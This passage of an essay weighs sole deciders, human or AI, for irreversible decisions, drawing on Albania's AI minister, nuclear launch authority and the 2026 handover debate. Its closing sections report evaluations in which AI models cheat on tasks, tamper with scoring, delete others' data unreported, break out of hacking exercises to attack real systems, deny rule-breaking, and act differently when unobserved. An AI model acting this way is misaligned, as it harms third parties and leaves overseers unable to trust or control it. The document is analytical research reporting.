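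Rama is legally in charge of the virtual ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September under which he "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of it. AKSHI also reports directly to him. Anliker, writing for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* about six months later, found it unclear who programs and supervises Diella, what data it uses or how it reaches decisions. Diella's code is not public. Rama has stressed that Diella has no cousins to favour, but he has also called it his daughter, "very loyal to her father", which is an odd quality to praise in a system meant to police his government's contracts.

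In December 2025 prosecutors placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) describes the accusation that they worked with criminal intermediaries to control tenders and intimidate people. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged both, along with two owners of technology companies, and authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur's kidnappers threatened in 2025 to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. IntelliNews found that there had been no indictment, although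 some reports say there was one.

The inquiry has since reached the intelligence service. In September 2026 a special court suspended its director, Vlora Hyseni, and ordered her house arrest while she was at a conference of intelligence chiefs in Azerbaijan, according to Albanian Insider Agency's *Vlora Hyseni jashtë vendit* (2026). In November she was also charged with passive corruption and money laundering. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reports that investigators traced two transfers of €250,000 each to a German company allegedly linked to one of her brothers, and suspect that the money paid for information and support. The investigation is still open, and the accusations are unproven.

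The story shows several routes to capture. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* notes that the agency's director followed Rama into national government in 2013, and that the agency's budget rose sharply after it came under the prime minister's office in 2017. The alleged kidnapping was a threat against someone who challenged the agency's decisions. If the charges against Hyseni are true, an official responsible for uncovering such schemes was selling information to the people behind one.

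The case is weak evidence about AI deciders, because Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and there is no sign that Diella has ever settled a tender. Rama has said it will eventually help to evaluate them, and Shehu, reporting for Deutsche Welle, wrote that it could one day make official determinations. In November 2026 the Albanian press still called it a minister. Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* described it helping people find online services and fill in forms, while 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* covered a video message in which it presented a plan to centralize procurement. But having no relatives to favor protects a system against only one kind of corruption. If the charges are true, people who rigged tenders controlled Diella, which was supposed to stop them.

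### When the decider is missing

In October 1919 a stroke left President Woodrow Wilson partly paralysed. He stayed in office for another 17 months, while his wife Edith decided which papers and visitors reached him. The constitution allowed the vice-president to step in if a president became unable to serve, but it did not say who should make that judgment, and nobody made it. The Twenty-fifth Amendment added a procedure for this in 1967. A decider too ill to rule is also easy to capture, because whoever controls access to it can speak in its name.

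A healthy decider might be out of action 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year. If the choice goes back to the five actors whenever the decider is unavailable, the risk of the harmful step rises from 0.16 to 0.58 on those days. This would hardly matter if irreversible questions came up at random, but the backers of a step can wait for an absence with their plans ready.

The principals could rule that no step may go ahead while the post is empty, but that would give anyone who opposes a step a reason to remove the decider.

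Naming successors shortens the gap without a decider but gives outsiders more people to capture. If an outsider has an independent 10% chance of capturing each of three people, the decider and two successors, it has a 27% chance of capturing at least one. An outsider who can also remove people, by scandal or murder, needs only one ally in the line. A copy could replace an AI decider within seconds, but it would share any fault in the original's design. A backup from another developer might avoid the fault, though its judgment would also differ.

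The hardest loss to repair may be the loss of outside experts who could notice the decider's mistakes. When many governments judge a step separately, each has a reason to employ scientists and officials who know the subject. Once a single decider makes the decision, governments have less reason to keep paying them. If three outside groups, working independently, would each spot a bad ruling half the time, at least one would spot it 7 times in 8. If all three closed, no outside group would be left to spot it, and the decider's record would look perfect despite its mistakes.

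Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow process in which people hand more and more authority to AI systems until they can't realistically take it back. They add that delegation doesn't lead to this as long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A sole decider with a lasting mandate would strain all three, even if it never made a bad decision.

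### How much one person matters

It is hard to measure how much depends on who holds a post. A good leader may help a country grow, but growth may also help a leader stay in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites findings that coups are rarer when growth is good and that US presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from illness or accident after the Second World War. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so if growth then changes by more than it usually varies, the change of leader is the likely cause. They compared growth in the years just before and just after each of the 57 deaths for which they had figures.

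Growth did change after leaders died. A leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make the economy about 16% larger after a decade than under an average leader. The effects were strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints, while the deaths of democratic leaders made little detectable difference.

Easterly and Pennings (2020) reached a partly different result in *Leader Value Added*. They estimated every national leader's contribution to economic growth since 1950 and found that non-democratic leaders were no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect. Both findings can be true, because Jones and Olken tested whether leaders matter as a group, whereas Easterly and Pennings looked for individual leaders whose effect could be distinguished from noise. Growth in autocracies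 may be erratic enough to hide even a large individual effect.

Easterly and Pennings also found that average growth during a leader's time in office is "largely useless" for measuring what the leader contributed. Even with yearly growth figures, economists struggle to tell good leaders from lucky ones, so it would be harder still to judge a sole decider by a few rulings.

A sole decider with no court or parliament above it would resemble an autocrat more than a democratic leader. If Jones and Olken are right about autocrats, the outcome would depend heavily on who held the post.

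### The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons

Only the president of the United States can order the use of the country's nuclear weapons, which gives one person something close to the final say on an irreversible decision. The arrangement began as a restraint. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, American commanders planned to use a third device on 19 August. Harry Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval, as Kos and Gibbons (2025) recount in *A Sobering Duty*. He took the decision away from commanders who might each have made it alone, as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse is supposed to do.

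In 1948, the National Security Council put in writing that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, this authority rests largely on policy tradition, though officials often cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. *Defense Primer Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (Woolf, 2016), a summary for Congress, treats the authority as inherent in that role. If the authority rests on tradition, a new policy or law can end it, but Congress may not be able to remove a power that the Constitution gives.

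The main argument for giving a US president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is speed. A missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, which might leave the president ten minutes or less to respond. Members of a committee could be asleep, out of reach or dead. Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian instead of a general, and it means an enemy can't count on disagreement within a council to delay a response.

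Writing for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn argue against letting the US president order a nuclear strike alone. They object that the procedures date from a different era and favour "speed over consultation and deliberation". The president may ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement. A president who was confused, enraged or badly informed could therefore give a valid order, and an officer who thought it unlawful would have only minutes to decide whether to refuse.

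The argument that one person must decide because time is short applies to retaliation while incoming missiles are in the air. It gives little support to sole authority over a first strike, where the president chooses the moment and could take an hour to consult others. Some members of Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons, but Congress has not passed such a law.

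The president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons is still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the purpose of the nuclear command network as supporting the president's exercise of that authority. The Pentagon is replacing much of this network, which some estimate at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the country's top general had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* notes that no evidence corroborates this and that established protocol gives a general no such veto. Even if the story were true, the president would have been stopped only because one officer was willing to break protocol.

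Shu and Wei name nuclear command among the systems designed so that no single point of failure can trigger irreversible harm. American missile crews do need two officers to launch, but the president can order a launch alone. The system is therefore carefully protected against a false order from lower ranks but has few safeguards against a bad order from the president.

The Soviet submarine B-59 had the opposite arrangement, with several officers aboard who had lost contact with their superiors in Moscow. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make the submarine surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Men on board were collapsing from the heat and bad air. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on the submarine, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered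 the torpedo made ready. In the best-known version, three officers had to agree to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused.

Much of this is disputed. In Orlov's account there was no vote, and Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Other veterans of the operation doubted that Savitsky gave the order to ready the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov himself placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns nearby. It is also unclear whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent, since on other submarines the consent of the captain and the political officer was apparently enough.

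The B-59 incident supports sole authority in one respect. Four submarines on that mission each carried a nuclear torpedo, and Moscow had no physical means of preventing a frightened crew from firing one, so the most alarmed of the four captains might have started a war. A lock that opened only with a code from Moscow would have removed that danger, but it would have given no protection if Moscow itself had been wrong. On B-59, Savitsky had an officer of his own rank, Arkhipov, to argue with. That was partly luck, because Arkhipov was aboard as the brigade's chief of staff, and not every submarine in the group carried an officer like him.

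## The arguments for and against an AI as decider

The idea of an AI decider appeals partly because of the hope that a machine would judge better than people do and would be free of human failings. A president can have a stroke, and a captain in an overheated submarine can mistake practice charges for the start of a war. A few researchers proposed AI systems for the role long before anyone could build one. By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing about the idea in public.

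### Extrapolated wishes and a temporary nanny

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed an aim for a very powerful AI whose makers don't trust their own values. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and it would act only where those predicted wishes agree. If half of humanity would, after thinking it through, want to settle other star systems and half would not, the AI would leave the matter alone. If nearly everybody would come to oppose publishing instructions for making a plague, it could block publication over the objections of people who favour it today.

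Yudkowsky also hoped that counting everybody's wishes would leave nobody with a reason to fight over who wrote the AI's goals. He considered adding a "last judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and veto it but change nothing else. Soon after publishing the proposal, he came to regard it as obsolete. Nobody has worked out how to calculate what billions of people would want under conditions that none of them has experienced.

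Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a more temporary decider in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). The singularity is the point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow. Goertzel's AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from building technology that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of humanity would oppose, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

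This decider would have enforcement power and an expiry date, but nobody could force a machine in command of the robots to step down. It would step down on time only if its makers had got its aims right, in which case the date would matter much less.

### Aims that don't drift

Human institutions seem badly suited to a long reflection, because a small yearly risk of capture becomes a near certainty over ten thousand years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most work, could make an institution far more stable. The interpretation of a charter changes over time because its authors die and their successors must guess what they meant. An institution run by AI could store a complete copy of a system that understood the founders' aims, and restart it to consult on a hard case a thousand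 years later. They think such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no rival could overthrow it.

Storing several copies greatly reduces the chance that the institution will lose its aims. Suppose a stored copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year. A single copy would almost certainly not survive ten thousand years. With five copies in separate places, and a yearly check that repairs any copy that differs from the majority, the institution loses its aims only if three or more fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million a year, which is about one in 10,000 over the whole period. The calculation assumes independent failures, so it covers decay and local accidents but not a flaw that all five copies share.

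Stability would also reduce the risk that comes with successors. A long line of human deciders is risky because each brings a new error. Restarting the original AI should bring roughly the same error every time, so the risk would stay close to that of a single ruling. But the AI would also keep any mistakes it started with, so one built in Aristotle's Athens might still be defending slavery.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would be feasible, but that doesn't make it wise. Stability also isn't a reason to prefer an AI decider to a human one. Until now, death has been one of the few reliable limits on dictators, but a dictator could have AI systems enforce his wishes long after he died.

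Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who was then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think about ethics and change their values as a result. The systems would first have to be aligned, coherent and well tested. This approach, nearly the opposite of a fixed charter, would avoid locking in today's moral errors. But tests before an AI's appointment can only examine the values it has at that point. If it later issued rulings that people found appalling, they would have trouble telling whether it understood ethics better than they did or had gone wrong. A human trustee raises the same difficulty, though one person's reflections probably wouldn't lead as far from everyone else's views.

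### Alexander's five proposals

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, which gave the current dispute much of its vocabulary. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to treat as one. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverism is the view that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

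He describes five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. A president or a god decides alone, while many AI representatives vote in a parliament. Night watchmen could work alone or in groups. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them, so an AI confined to that job would have the narrowest mandate of the five. It might block a recipe for a plague, but it would have no authority to decide whether humanity settles other star systems.

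The "God" version has no limits. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit", a passage quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). Teslo, a scientist and writer, takes this to be the version Alexander favours, and doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent.

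Nearly everything depends on that condition. Prompting an AI to arrange the whole world gives it every possible decision, and Herrmann and colleagues showed that this kind of trust leaves no room for disagreement. Earlier good behaviour would prove as little about the AI as it does about an ambitious human candidate, but a human could not rearrange the world without millions of helpers, some of whom might refuse.

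A parliament of AI systems looks safer than a single AI decider, though perhaps not by much. If a hundred AI representatives acted on the average of their estimates, and their errors were as similar as those of the three AI models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, they would take the harmful step about 13 times in 100, compared with 16 for a single decider. A parliament would be more useful where people want different things. Nations that prefer different temperatures each need a representative, and an AI could fill that role even if it reasoned much like the others.

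### Knowing better and being in charge

Teslo's main complaint is about consent. She moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 and met people at AI companies who took human disempowerment for granted, including one who called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but still better than everyone dying. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or where most of humanity would get to agree to it. Parekh reports that Teslo, relying on her conversations as a newcomer rather than a survey, estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them.

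Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that superior judgment can often make up for missing consent, provided people comply better with their own reasons by following an authority than by judging for themselves. He thinks they should then let its directives replace their own weighing of the case, as nineteen of the twenty nations would if they left the decision about the aerosols to the twentieth.

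Raz's test applies separately to each subject and each person, so an AI could pass it on virology and fail it on the purpose of human life. It could also have authority over a layperson but not over a specialist who knew more than it did. Raz added an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. For example, most people would not want a stranger to choose their spouse, however good the stranger's record. Teslo's objection is, in effect, that the direction of civilization is one of these matters. That seems right for settling the galaxy but much less so for releasing a virus, where few people would accept a worse outcome in order to make the choice themselves.

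In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund made a more general objection to rule by those who know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should eat less salt, but this gives her no right to control what he eats. Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so a claim to wisdom can't provide one, even when it is true. He adds that any group chosen for its knowledge may share biases that nobody has identified.

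Estlund was writing about rule by educated people, and his argument applies equally to human and machine deciders. It would allow either if everybody had reason to accept how the decider was chosen. A difficulty for both Estlund and Teslo is that people haven't consented to the present arrangement either. If any of twenty nations may cool the planet, the one most optimistic about cooling decides for the other nineteen, who never agreed to that. So although the lack of consent counts against imposing a decider, it isn't a reason to have none.

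Polls suggest that consent to a full handover would be hard to get, although the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority would reject a carefree life as well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. The comparison to pets probably makes the opposition look stronger than it is. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which asked a milder question, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. About 69% of British respondents were against, while 75% of those in China were in favour. But an algorithm that other members can outvote has far less power than a sole decider, and most respondents had not yet used a chatbot.

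### Whether anybody has a single will to hand over

Jack Despain Zhou, who writes as Tracing Woodgrains, objects to the idea of alignment itself. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) argues that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills struggling for control. No complex mind agrees even with itself, so an AI has nothing to align with perfectly, and nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition to outsource. He argues that a permanent peace among such wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, and he states for the record that he does not consent.

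Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal partly allowed for disagreement, since his AI would act only where people's wishes agreed. But on some questions a decider can't avoid taking sides. When any of several states can launch a starship, for example, an AI that does nothing leaves the decision to whichever state is most eager.

Zhou says that no good comes of anyone, human or machine, taking absolute power. This objection applies equally to Alexander's "God" and to a world dictator, but it is weaker against a decider that has no army and rules only on a short list of irreversible steps. The point about permanent losers still applies to that decider, as it does to a majority vote, because opponents of an irreversible step can't undo it by winning the next election. This is a reason to take fewer irreversible steps, whoever decides.

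Some of Zhou's points concern AI in particular. He thinks people are right to put people first, as parents put their own children first, and he doesn't want a future in which humans become irrelevant. On those grounds, someone who cares about humans governing themselves could accept a human decider but refuse an AI that ruled in exactly the same way. This preference makes no difference under the tallest-decides rule, because only the value of the step counts, not who took it.

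### Drifting into it

AI systems may end up in charge without anyone deciding that they should be. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that this will happen the industry's "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard in October, he said that people accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and that he despised it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). The next month he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

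Ball argues from evidence that people who believed in the consensus five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI systems to put far more people out of work than they have. This is a fair point about employment forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about who will hold authority once AI gives better answers than ministers do. Ball concedes that he could be wrong, and he thinks many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned if companies run by AI begin to outperform those run by people.

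*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon describing a mechanism for this drift. Whatever their original goals, organizations that commit themselves to AI do better than those that hold back, so they hand over more and more to it. Competition among companies has the same effect as optimism among the twenty nations, because the least reluctant one sets the pace for the rest.

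Control could pass to AI piece by piece. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* distinguishes a company that lets AI run its research, safety and product releases from one that also lets AI handle its dealings with governments. It treats a handoff by a government, a group of governments or humanity as a whole as a further step. The essay suggests that handoff might slow things down, although people usually expect it to speed them up. A single AI with no rivals could in principle run a long reflection. Taking control back would be harder. One reader of the essay comments that keeping human institutions in place is probably not enough, because the greater danger is that they waste away from disuse. People can also lose the habit of judgment under a human ruler, but the ruler's staff and eventual successor are at least people who have to learn the job.

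### What the companies say

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They don't want to rely on alignment alone because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They say they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it.

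The concern that people can't check a decider's rulings applies much more to an AI than to a human. People can usually follow a clever judge's reasoning, and they can remove her if they don't like it. The concern is also in tension with the case for appointing a decider, because the more an AI knows that the people it acts for don't, the more useful its rulings are and the harder they are to check.

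*People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary by the education writer Stephen Downes, calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but if limits can be loosened, someone has to decide when. If each company judges its own safeguards, the most confident company will pass the threshold first. Altman and Brockman both think that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but they differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

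Anthropic is the main company suspected of favouring an AI decider. On 25 November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI systems and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He said his essays had constantly argued that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI.

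Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points to a 2023 company slide, revealed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely also argues that no electorate voted to build machines that replace human workers, so building them is hard to reconcile with democratic governance. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds Amodei's disavowal of handover consistent with his other public statements, and doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

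The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Surrendering free will, surrendering some decisions and giving AI lasting final control are very different, and Amodei denied the most extreme in the words quoted. An AI that ruled on irreversible steps under a mandate from elected governments would arguably be governed by a democratic process. His reply therefore rules out Alexander's "God" more clearly than it does "President Claude".

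Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 to describe how its AI models should think and behave. In it, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems act on their own in more situations as trust grows, but treats giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step. It says such decisions call for extreme caution and that it wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. The constitution also forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. These passages leave the question of handover for later. An opponent of handover may find that evasive, though a promise about the distant future would be hard to believe anyway.

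Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). A model that always accepts shutdown can't hold irrevocable power, but it could still make an irreversible decision. If it approved the release of a self-spreading organism, shutting it down the next day wouldn't stop the organism from spreading.

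### The alternatives to a handover

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, dislikes handover but thinks its opponents have little to offer instead. He considers every other plan he knows of "at least as doomed or cursed", except not building superintelligent AI at all. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted, have no better solution, and hope to work something out later with help from wiser AI.

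The computer scientist Boaz Barak has sketched an alternative in which people use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep the aligned ones far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks well of the attempt but points out that it needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

Parekh, an investor and writer, prefers billions of AI systems working for eight billion people to one or two in charge. This would spread power, but it would bring back the unilateralist's curse on an enormous scale for irreversible steps. Suppose a single decider would approve a particular step once in 740 times. If a thousand such actors could each take that step, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would take it is 74%. Many of those AI systems would be copies that make the same mistakes,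 which lowers the figure, but their owners would give them very different goals.

Alternatively, a few people could stay in charge, with powerful AI at their command. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* defends what he calls plan C, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, spend their lead on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that this amounts to openly racing for dominance, since in both cases a small group says that powerful AI is dangerous and that they should have it first because they are the good guys. The group would in effect decide alone when to release the most dangerous technology in the world. Nobody would have elected or tested them to do so, so rejecting rule by AI doesn't avoid the problem of consent.

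Not building superintelligence has considerable public support. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such limits, but the survey's wording probably doesn't explain so large a majority. A ban would still need somebody to judge the proof of safety and control. Without such a judge, the ban, like the long reflection, would last only until the first company or government decided it was time to build superintelligence.

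## What tests of current AI systems show about trusting one with a final decision

Anyone judging whether an AI system is safe enough to make final decisions would have to rely mostly on tests. The tests would need to show that its judgment is accurate, that its rulings change when the facts change but not when someone rewords the question, that it stays within its mandate, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Researchers and companies published evidence on all of this in 2026, but much of it comes from forecasting contests and hacking exercises, which are very different from deciding whether to settle the galaxy.

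### Accuracy on questions about the near future

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems, or "bots", with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave the actual outcome, so on a yes-or-no question a lead of 0.26 is like giving that outcome 60.16% instead of 60%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

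However, a sole decider would be a single forecaster, and the best individual people did somewhat better than the best individual bots. When Wilson ranked each person and bot separately, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another set of questions. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment, which sells their predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. The company has a stake in the answer, but its argument is worth taking seriously. It argues that an AI that starts from market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecast about the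 US Federal Reserve after striking news, and they were right. An AI ruling on an unprecedented step would have no market price to start from.

Good Judgment also points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. They have to be, because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. An irreversible decision gives much less feedback. For example, a decider that forbids the release of a new organism never learns what the release would have done. Even a perfect forecast of the consequences would not settle how good or bad those consequences were, which is most of what people would argue about in a long reflection.

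Forecasting scores are also a poor measure of judgment about rare disasters. Suppose two AIs forecast 100 independent accidents, each with a true chance of 1%. One AI always answers 1% and the other always answers 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the accidents happens, and in that case the second AI scores better, although it underestimates the danger tenfold. If a step could start a plague, the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk might determine whether the AI approves it.

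### Staying within the mandate

A decider with a narrow mandate would have to stay within it even when exceeding it would help finish the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, measures something close to this by recording how often 20 AI models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, a model asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

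| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Two models from Google are far apart here, so knowing the developer may not help much in predicting how a particular system behaves. Averages can also hide differences between scenarios. A rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios might mean that a model cheats about once in 125 runs in every scenario, or that it cheats one time in five in a single scenario and never in the others. A sole decider would face one unusual kind of question, so its principals would need to know which.

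These results are relevant to grave decisions only to the extent that small cheats predict large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that they do. In some support of this view, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions that Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high rate of cheating is therefore a good reason to reject a candidate, but a low rate is weaker evidence for trusting one, just as years of good behaviour in small matters prove little about an ambitious person.

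The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five AI models in hacking exercises, and all five cheated at least once. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the exercise or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats these figures as minimums because its AI monitor may have missed some cheating. The models did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked them.

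How these models broke the rules may matter more than how often they did. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. So a clearly written mandate wouldn't be enough, because a decider could understand it and still exceed it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

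Anthropic blames recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm, and biased reasoning, a habit of reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The company found no sign that the models had hidden what they did or pursued any goal beyond solving the exercise. That is reassuring about power-seeking, but excessive zeal would also be dangerous in a decider. For example, an AI asked to rule on a disputed organism might break into a laboratory's records to settle the facts.

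These models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, and their task was to attack a computer, so their conduct may not be typical. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its first search for such incidents, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, also missed one of the four.

### Running the same case again

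Researchers can restart an AI system from any point in its record, edit its input and compare the results, which is impossible with a human judge. Anthropic did this with three of the incidents.

Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make this less plausible, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it hardly changed its actions and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

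Changing course was right in both cases, so a stable decider can't just be one that always gives the same answer. Mythos 5 was too stable because it continued despite facts that should have made it stop.

The model was also swayed by things that should have made no difference. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of it the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model's reading of a fact therefore seems to have depended on how far it had already gone with the attack. When questioned afterwards, it answered inconsistently, and it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

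A single run can also make a model look more reliable than it is. An internal research model eventually realized that it was attacking real systems and stopped at once. But it carried on in most re-runs, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

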